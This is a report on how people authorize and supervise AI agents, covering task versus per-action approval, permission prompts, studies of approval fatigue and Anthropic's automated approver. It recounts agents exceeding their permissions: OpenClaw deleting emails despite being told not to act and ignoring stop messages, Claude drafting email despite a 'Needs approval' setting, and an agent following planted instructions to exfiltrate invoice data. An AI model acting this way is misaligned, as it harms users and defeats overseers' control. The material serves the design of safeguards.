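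Limits on actions and resources also do not prevent misuse that stays within them. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and each payment was permitted on its own. Thomas and Sandhu's usage counts address this problem because a permission to pay once expires after the first payment.

### The argument for task authorization

The case for authorizing tasks rests on four premises:

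1. A sponsor can state the goal and the main limits before the work starts.
2. Most of the steps in an ordinary task fall within those limits.
3. Software outside the agent can enforce them.
4. A person makes a better decision about one bounded task than about a long series of separate actions.

If all four hold, people should authorize the task and save individual approvals for steps outside its scope.

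Wikipedia's approvals support the first premise for repetitive work, and the 71 tasks that PAuth could run as originally worded support it for simple errands. Software tasks are harder to describe completely. PAuth's tests also give some support to the second premise. Of the 100 tasks, 44 required at least three tool calls and 26 at least five, yet a complete description of the task covered every call. The third premise is well supported for actions and resources, but much less so for limits that depend on meaning, such as a ban on promising customers a repair date.

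The fourth premise has the least support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants without software backgrounds set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow the action, forbid it or have the agent ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Most were unwilling to decide beforehand. But their general rules covered a whole simulated day, and someone authorizing a single task has a much clearer idea of what it will involve.

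Wang and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that nobody can specify a task completely in advance. A sponsor who tries to cover every possibility will grant too much permission, while one who grants only what is plainly necessary will leave the agent stuck.

Supporters can reply that the first grant need not be complete, because the sponsor can start with a narrow scope and extend it when the agent asks. For example, in Progent, a research system that Hagverdiyev describes, a model can propose changes to the agent's permissions during the task, and software checks whether each change narrows or widens them. Only changes that widen them need approval. In the date test, the agent would find the fault in the library, stop, and show the developer the comment it proposed to post. The developer could then decide with information that did not exist when the task began.

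This reply answers the objection only if such requests are uncommon. If the agent needs an extension every few minutes, the developer is back to approving actions one at a time. The agent also has to respond sensibly to a refusal. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, Qwen3 4B always continued safely after a refusal, taking either a permitted action or none. Mistral 7B did so only about 54% of the time with the basic limited token. Its other attempts included invalid output, but none caused harm.

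Extensions can also accumulate. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Each extension therefore needs its own limits. For example, the developer could let the agent post one comment on one issue before the end of the day, using the text it has shown.

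## Approving each action

A developer who permits one comment on one issue, with the text already on the screen, is close to approving an action rather than authorizing a task. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent systems, distinguishes the two by what a person agrees to. An approval covers one exact effect in one exact situation, never a goal. It could cover "Post these two sentences on issue 212 of the date library", which is an effect on a single target, but not "Fix the date test", which is a goal that an agent could reach in many ways.

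In the lecture's example, an agent prepares to publish a make-up quiz. The request for approval lists the course, the quiz, the one student who will take it, and the opening and closing times. It also includes a hash of the questions, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them. A request to approve the comment in the date test could look like this:

```
operation:  post one comment
target:     date library, issue 212
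account:    the developer's
text:       "Adding 30 days to 31 January gives the wrong date
            in version 4.2. Is this a known bug?"
expires:    15 minutes after approval
```

The 15 minutes come from the lecture, where each approval is also valid for only one use. If nobody is available to answer, the program has to stop, because silence does not count as permission. Programs that run unattended need particular care because they show no approval prompt unless their developers build one.

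### Approving a description

Suppose the agent describes its comment as "Ask the maintainers about a date bug", but the text it is about to post also contains twenty lines of the company's invoice code. A developer who sees only the description will probably approve the comment without knowing that it includes the code. The agent may have left the code out of the description because of a planted instruction, or just because the description was short.

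*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect the user. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. The second condition resembles a European rule for online payments, under which a payer's authentication code works only for the amount and payee that the payer saw.

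To meet it, a program outside the agent's reach turns each tool call into a standard record of its effect, Δ, which includes the tool, its arguments and the session. It then computes a hash of the record, h(Δ), and stores it with the approval. Before it runs an operation Δ′, the program checks that

h(Δ′) = h(Δ)

and refuses if the two differ. If the agent adds a recipient or a line of code after the developer says yes, the hashes no longer match.

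This check is useless if the developer was looking at something other than Δ. The trusted program must therefore generate the display from Δ, and different effects must produce different displays. The agent's explanation may appear only in an area marked as untrusted. The agent must also be unable to answer the approval prompt, so "reply yes to continue" is not acceptable in a chat where the agent can write.

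Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements are not enough, because a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen shows accurately. An approval tied to the text "npm test" would still match after someone changed the test script. Adding a hash of the script would detect the change, but the developer would still have to read the script to know what it does.

### What triggers a prompt

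UT Austin sorts effects by their consequences and by how easily someone can reverse them:

| Kind of effect | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reading a repository or logs | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Local and reversible | Editing a working copy, running tests | Automatic, with a record of the changes |
| Shared and reversible | Opening a draft pull request | Notification |
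| External and consequential | Sending email, publishing grades, deploying software | A person approves the exact effect |
| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a master key | Two people, or an emergency procedure |

Under this scheme, an agent fixing the date test would work without interruption but would need approval to write to the library's maintainers. It would also need approval for any merge that released the software to customers.

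Claude Code's manual mode instead bases approval first on the type of tool. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, reading a file needs no approval, while editing a file or running a shell command does. Commands on a read-only list, such as "ls" and "grep", are exempt, but the program prompts for any command it cannot fully parse. Software can apply such rules quickly, but they do not reflect the consequences of an action well, since a harmless edit and a public comment can each produce a prompt.

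Users can change which actions trigger a request for approval. Anthropic describes a setting that requires human approval for pushes and pull requests, and such rules still produce a prompt in auto mode. However, they match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses the equivalent "git -C . push". The company recommends operating-system restrictions for limits that must hold however the agent words a command.

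Sometimes an agent acts without asking, even when the user has required approval. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking them. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to remove its access to the tool. A draft does little harm, but a user who chooses that setting has good reason to expect to be asked.

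The opposite problem is an agent that keeps asking for approval until someone gives in. Kodathala and colleagues propose limiting how often an agent can ask, merging duplicate requests and locking out an agent after repeated refusals.

A person may also want to approve an action with a change. Claude Code lets users attach a note to their answer, but if the answer is yes, the model receives the note only after the action has run. If a developer answers "yes, but leave out the version number", the version number will still appear on the public page. To get the change, the developer has to answer "no" and attach the correction. The agent then continues working and can propose a new comment.

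### When one answer covers many actions

Several of the permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed offer choices modeled on mobile phones, such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". Only "Once" approves a single action. A person who chooses "Always" gives a standing permission, which also covers future actions they have not seen.

These permissions can be much broader than the action that prompted them. Devbox, for example, runs other commands inside a project's development environment. Anthropic points out that a rule allowing "devbox run *" also allows a command that deletes everything in the current folder. If a developer chooses "don't ask again" for several commands joined together, Claude Code can save up to five rules from that one answer.

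Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow, which helps keep developers from approving more than they realize. But the prompt can show only the rule, so the developer still has to imagine which commands might match it later. Users have less control in two of the research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, which update their policies from a user's answers and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update.

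A permission for repeated actions can have firmer limits. Kodathala and colleagues require every later action to match all the details the person approved, except those the person explicitly left open within a stated bound. The permission also needs an expiry time and, as in Thomas and Sandhu's model, a limit on its uses. For instance, the developer could allow the agent to push any changes to the invoice code to the branch "fix-due-date", up to ten times before 18:00. Such a permission authorizes a small task, so it should be judged as a task authorization.

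Approving a batch is different because the person can see every action in it. If an agent lists 300 emails and asks to delete them, one approval covers only those 300 deletions, and the program can block any others. However, the person may not read the whole list.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other accounts. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway.

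Yue's screenshots show that the agent kept issuing commands after she told it to stop. At 6:00 she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and shut down its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to the agent's own message in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

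Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces older text with a shorter version when an agent has accumulated more than its model can take in at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the emails counted toward this limit, so a large inbox could push out an instruction given in the chat. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue called her decision to move on to the full inbox a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

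The agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, which does not fit Yue's explanation. As with Replit's agent, such a statement is poor evidence of what happened inside the model. The safeguard was weak under either explanation, because the emails' only protection was an instruction that the model had to retain and obey.

An enforced prompt works even if the model has lost every instruction about asking, because the program that carries out tool calls holds the delete command until a person answers. In their classification of permission systems, Michael and Roesner put reliance on an agent's best efforts under "None", meaning no known enforcement.

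After the incident, the agent saved a "hard rule" in its memory file to show a plan and get approval before any bulk operation. Tom's Hardware notes that the file's contents survive compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but the model can still act against it. Commenters also told Yue that OpenClaw's software recognizes a plain "stop" message. The software would enforce that command, but none of the messages in her screenshots contained only that word.

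Least privilege would have helped too. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make with permission to read email but not to delete it.

### What only the person knows

The best argument for approving each action is that the person has information the agent lacks. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all the temporary files in a project, which may be safe or harmful depending on how the user works. A request rarely contains such details, and even a more capable model cannot recover information that nobody gave it. In the date test, the developer may know that the company is about to replace the library, or that a colleague is already talking to its maintainers. A developer who sees the proposed comment can use that knowledge.

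This argument shows that the person has to supply the missing information, but they can do that with a written rule instead of approving every action. Wang and colleagues themselves propose that software look for ambiguities in a request and ask about them before work begins, to reduce later interruptions. Approving an action just before it happens is most useful when the decision depends on something that did not exist earlier, such as the wording of a comment. It adds little when an agent keeps rerunning the same tests.

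The person may also lack the information needed to decide well. The developer knows what must stay private, but may not know which files the agent read an hour ago or what it copied from them.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an action can break a user's rules. A local violation is visible in the action itself, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient. A cumulative violation is visible only when someone connects the action to earlier steps.

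In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions and follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

Sending the file would do what the user prohibited, even though the user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is what one would expect. Tying the approval to the exact file and recipient would not help, because the agent intends to send that file to that person. The user could discover the problem by opening the attachment, but the prompt gives them no particular reason to.

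Opening the file would not always be enough. Suppose the agent in the date test copies a real customer's invoice into a test file, and the developer allows it. The agent later proposes a public comment with an example of the bug that uses the customer's number and payment date. The developer can read the whole comment and still assume the agent made up the values.

A complete log would contain the missing step, but the reviewer would have to find it. Hossain and colleagues designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that does some of this searching. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action. It also explains in plain words that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and highlights the log entries that support this. It does not indicate whether the action breaks the restriction.

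### An experiment with four interfaces

The researchers tested the ledger with 80 people, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each person reviewed 12 proposed actions involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the proposals violated the user's restrictions, some on their own and some in combination with earlier actions.

The conventional prompt briefly described the action. A more detailed prompt added the exact arguments of the tool call. The chronological log also showed the user's restriction and every earlier event. The ledger showed the same facts as the log but connected the relevant events.

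| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Correct answers about the action | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

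The rate of unsafe approvals was 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. The log alone accounted for 22.5 of those points, so most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. With either of the two fullest interfaces, the median decision took more than twice as long as with the conventional prompt, and participants rated both interfaces as considerably more demanding.

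Whether the ledger works better than the log is uncertain. After adjusting for factors such as workflow length, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but their model gave a 95% probability that the true difference lay between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). The evidence that the ledger saved time, about five seconds per decision, was somewhat stronger.

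People using the ledger still approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 29 of 80 with the log. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, there were seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

The fall from 55.0% to 24.2% may not apply to people supervising their own agents. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Real violations would also be far rarer than the experiment's one in two, which may make reviewers less alert. The conventional prompt did not display the user's restriction, but people who wrote a restriction themselves might remember it. The experiment also did not test the main argument for action approval, because the participants judged someone else's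 rules and had no private knowledge to contribute.

The statements that participants saw were also correct, and a working product would have to generate them itself. The researchers built a monitor that records where each file came from. If the agent makes a new file from several others, the monitor adds the history of all of them to the new file's record. That history is not enough to judge the invoice case, because legitimate totals also come from the raw rows, so the monitor also compares how the agent made the file with what the user allowed. If its records are incomplete, it reports the result as unknown.

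In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 legitimate cases. The researchers then let the monitor block actions directly. An agent using Llama 3.1 8B carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs without the monitor and in six with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 legitimate tasks without the monitor and 100 with it.

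Those results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69, and blocking every unknown case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. A coding agent can easily leave such gaps, for example by running a script that copies data between files without a separate tool call for each copy.

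## How people respond to permission prompts

The 80 people who compared approval interfaces had nothing to do except judge proposals. A developer supervising an agent is usually busy with other work, and most prompts concern harmless commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Approving each action protects developers only if they still notice the rare command they should refuse.

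### What would show approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as what happens when people who have clicked "approve" many times stop looking closely at what they approve. The term does not cover people who ignored the prompts from the start, or who read every prompt but do not understand the commands.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because it depends both on how many prompts deserve a refusal and on how well the person spots them. Let p be the share of prompts that the person ought to refuse, h the chance that the person refuses one of those, and f the chance that the person refuses a harmless one. The overall refusal rate is then

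r = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a developer refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts, a refusal rate of 3%. If those 30 were the only dangerous ones, h is 100%. If the developer instead refused 30 harmless commands for being slow or unnecessary, and approved the only ten dangerous ones, h is zero.

Approval fatigue means that people become less likely to catch a prompt they should refuse as they answer more prompts. To measure it, researchers can plant a prompt that clearly deserves a refusal at different points in a session and count how many people catch it. If people approve so many prompts only because the prompts are harmless, they should catch the planted one as often after fifty prompts as after five.

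### Phone permissions

Researchers studied the same problem on phones before coding agents existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues examined a system that listed an app's permissions once, just before installation. They surveyed 308 Android users and observed others in person as they installed an app. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions.

Of the 24 people whose attention Felt and colleagues could assess in person, ten had never noticed the permission list. Another ten knew about it but did not look, and three of those said they used to. Felt and colleagues suggest that these three may have had warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed such a list. But three recollections are weak evidence, and fatigue cannot explain why ten people had never noticed the list. Many users also misunderstood what they read. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly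 answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

A phone could instead ask each time an app wants to use something sensitive. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, tested whether this was practical by giving 36 people modified phones for a week. Apps made the most sensitive kinds of request, such as reading the phone's location or text messages, 213 times an hour per person, or about once every 17 seconds. The researchers concluded that no phone could reasonably ask about each request. They also doubted that asking only the first time would work, because a person who lets an app see their location while using it may not expect the app to keep checking with the screen off.

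At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from the moments when apps had made such requests. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), most often because the request seemed unrelated to the app's purpose. Wijesekera and colleagues warned that frequent prompts would make people approve everything out of habit, but they did not test this. Their participants answered a few dozen questions at most, while looking at a screenshot and with no other work to finish.

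### The study of 1,053 testers

For Anthropic's August 2026 study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt caused no damage.

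The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's second model, the automated approver, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the approver alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped six, which determines the rest of the table:

| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
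| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' answers to the approver's would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, or 89.6% of the total. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the approver blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed, perhaps because the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognize.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the approver's refusal rate stayed the same. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, because testers should have refused the planted command whenever it appeared. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five testers in six approved the command even early in a session. Shorter sessions would therefore not make the prompts a reliable safeguard.

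Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Part of the drop would then come from differences between testers, and the effect of repetition would be smaller than it looks.

The artificial setting probably also made people less careful. The testers were not working on their own projects and could reasonably assume that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. Dangerous commands were also rare, at one per session, whereas half the proposals in the 80-person experiment were unsafe. People using a conventional prompt in that experiment refused 45% of the unsafe proposals, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

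The test also favored the approver. The danger was clear from the commands themselves, and Anthropic designed the approver to block destructive and irreversible actions. The study did not test decisions that depend on what only the developer knows. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the approver refused in the study. A program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, so the catch rates alone do not show which made better decisions overall.

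Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default in a product it sells. The vendor recorded the answers, but Anthropic's staff wrote the account, which omits the list of commands and the individual results. A different set of commands could change both catch rates, but only a very different set could reverse a difference of 800 commands to six, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

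### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Data from ordinary use avoid the artificial setting, but nobody knows which prompts users should have refused. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that the high rate suggests many people click by reflex. The rate could also be this high if users read the prompts carefully and rarely saw anything wrong.

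However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, even though they approve 97% of its commands. This gives some support to the idea that people make better decisions about a whole task than about a long series of actions. A developer who reads the plan "work around the date bug, then comment on the library's public issue page" can object to the comment, but might not notice it if it appeared as the fortieth command in a row.

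The gap could also arise if people paid equal attention to both. A plan contains many steps, and one bad step is enough reason to reject it. If users objected to each step independently 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps:

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39

The calculation shows that people could reject far more plans than commands without reading the plans more closely. However, it assumes that objections are independent, which real ones are not, and Anthropic does not say how long the plans were.

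Rejecting a plan may also mean something different from refusing a command. A user can reject a plan just to have it improved before work begins. Once the user accepts a plan, the commands that follow carry out what was agreed, so there is less to refuse. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful than others, or may save planning for difficult tasks where the agent is more likely to go wrong.

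The 39% also doesn't show that people would spot a dangerous step in a plan. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervened in an agent's work. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many of the rejected plans may therefore have been unsuitable but safe. A study that planted dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands, could show whether people notice them.

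Many people respond to permission prompts by reducing how many they see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. It says that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command for a language interpreter such as Python. Because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives, such a rule permits almost anything.

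Anthropic does not make clear whether these two percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. About 48% of users had given the agent nearly unlimited use of the shell if the percentages refer to all users, or about 24% if they refer only to those with a rule. Either way, a substantial minority had done this while their permission system still appeared to be on.

Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is harder to interpret because it includes both people who only let the agent run "npm test" freely and people who turned off every check. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, told Anthropic that prompts had been pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. If that is common, frequent prompts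 can leave people with less protection than a few well-chosen ones.

Broad rules also eliminate prompts for routine commands that the user would have approved, so the remaining prompts should be for somewhat less routine commands. This makes it a little harder to explain a 97% approval rate by harmless prompts alone.

### When people write the rules

If prompts wear people down, one remedy is to let them decide some permissions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared this approach with action approval and automated review. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions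 or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person to decide. The third group wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories, such as spending money or reading private information. Five actions fell outside the categories and ran without a prompt.

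| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules in advance blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between the actions, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than that of automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules saved little time because people had to write them first.

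Because these participants had mostly chosen "ask", they were prompted about most of the overreach, and they approved two-thirds of it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions, as intended. Every action involving private information was overreach in this simulation, so forbidding that category would have blocked nothing useful, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for it.

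Approval fatigue does not readily explain this result, because people with rules saw fewer prompts than those asked about every action, yet approved more of the overreach. Selection could explain part of the difference in approval rates, since people who wrote "never" did not see prompts they would have refused. But when all seven actions are counted for every participant, about 60% of the overreach went ahead under the rules, compared with 40% when people were asked about every action. The experiment does not show why, but choosing "ask" may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

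Approving overreach was not always a mistake. All 31 people with rules who were asked about it let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, as did 88% of the people who were asked to approve each action. The original task did not include that call, but a user who wants it can authorize it when prompted. Other approvals are harder to defend as preferences, because they contradicted judgments that participants had made about examples of the same actions before the simulated day began. People with rules got 56 prompts about overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

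The study's setting limits how far these results apply to developers. Participants received $10 for about 11 minutes, with none of their own money or data at risk. Developers understand shell commands better and can write much narrower rules than "spending money". The group with rules also included people added after random assignment had ended, although the original sample gave a similar result. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group that allowed the most overreach, so users' satisfaction is a poor measure of how well a permission system protects them.

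### What developers say they do

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed developers who use coding agents. About half (105 of 202) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, as did 65 of the other 97 developers (67%). The difference was small enough to be due to chance, so a team can learn little about how carefully a developer handles prompts from how carefully they review code.

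The kind of action made some difference. Developers were least likely to approve requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without scrutiny, but 21% still did so often. The figure was 36% for requests to use the internet, outside services or connected tools. An agent can use such access to send data out or post publicly, and the results may never appear in the code the developer later reviews.

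Wu and colleagues suggest that approving an action is harder than reviewing code. A reviewer can examine a diff, which shows the changed lines, and return to it later, whereas a developer answering a prompt has to predict what a command will do before it runs. In keeping with this, developers who inspected diffs were less likely than others to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

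Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these 147 developers, 103 (70%) often did so for some kind of action, compared with 20 (43%) of the 46 who had not heard of one. The association remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose systems could cause physical or medical harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of seven kinds of action. These associations do not establish causes, but they give little reason to expect that warnings about incidents will make people read prompts.

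Because the survey relied on developers' self-reports, and because approving a familiar test command without close review is often sensible, Wu and colleagues treat such approvals as a habit rather than an error. They did not ask whether developers had already allowed certain commands, which would change the mix of prompts they saw.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly about changes in attention. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true figure is probably higher.

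One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another had three hours to deliver something and decided to read nothing until the work was done. Both would approve a dangerous command, but for different reasons. Fewer prompts might help the first person, but the second would probably approve even a single prompt without reading it when under a deadline.

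In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do, a high approval rate could reflect sensible triage, but about 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The practitioners were describing their own work, where they may well be more careful than in a test. They may also overestimate how often they notice risky requests, because someone who is skimming has to see that a command deletes something before deciding to read it closely.

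Salerno and colleagues conclude that systems that learn from a user's past answers should treat repeated approval as poor evidence of what the user wants, because it may come from fatigue or a deadline. A system that treated fifty hurried approvals as a preference would turn a lapse in attention into a standing permission. For the same reason, a long record of approvals in a user's own logs does not prove that a command is safe.

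Refusals can also be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking but continued the task. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to reject a single action and to rule out a whole approach. For example, a developer who refuses a command that reads a password file may also want to forbid every other way of getting the password.

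### Interrupting instead of approving

Some people who stop answering prompts continue to supervise the agent by interrupting it. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models. The Decoder reported that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this rose to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is roughly the work an agent does in response to one message.

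Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says experienced users step in when something seems unusual. The Decoder wrote in its heading that they "don't intervene much more often". The figures can support either emphasis, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but remained below one turn in ten.

A possible explanation is that experienced users supervise agents as they work instead of approving actions in advance. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when necessary, and 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. If so, developers who turn off the prompts may still be paying attention.

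Other explanations are less reassuring. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, acknowledges that part of the rise in automatic approval may just mean that people had learned to change the settings, since Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Experienced users may also give agents longer and harder tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt in each turn. People who dislike the product may leave long before their 750th session, which would increase the share of the experienced group who trusted it from the start.

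Interrupting an agent also protects people only from effects they can stop in time or undo afterward. It works well when an agent edits the wrong file, because the developer can restore the earlier version. Summer Yue was watching as OpenClaw deleted her email, but she still had to run to another computer while the deletions continued. In the date test, a developer who saw the agent post company code on the library's issue page could stop it from posting again, but the site would already have sent the first comment to everyone following the thread.

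## Letting a second model decide

An automated approver can stop such a comment before the agent posts it, even when the developer is not watching. Like a person answering prompts, it decides on one action at a time. But it usually has no evidence of the developer's wishes beyond what the developer has written, so it has to compare each action with the permission given in the request. It therefore applies a model's interpretation of the task authorization and, unlike a developer answering a prompt, cannot permit anything new.

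### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic sorts the agent's tool calls in auto mode into three tiers, and only the third reaches the approver.

| Tier | Actions | Does the approver check them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | No |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | No |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, connected services, starting other agents, and file changes outside the project | Yes |

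Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from the approver's review because they are routine and the user can review them later through version control. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules that would let almost any program run, such as one allowing every Python command. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the approver.

The approver works in two stages. The first is a quick check that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so Anthropic pays for the slower reasoning only when an action is flagged.

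The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the approver to allow an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

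The approver performed worse on examples of overreach when Anthropic included the explanations and results. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

With the results removed, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the approver cannot tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the approver some context. According to its August 2026 account, the approver now learns whether a push or pull request would go to a public repository, and whether a Git command might discard unsaved work.

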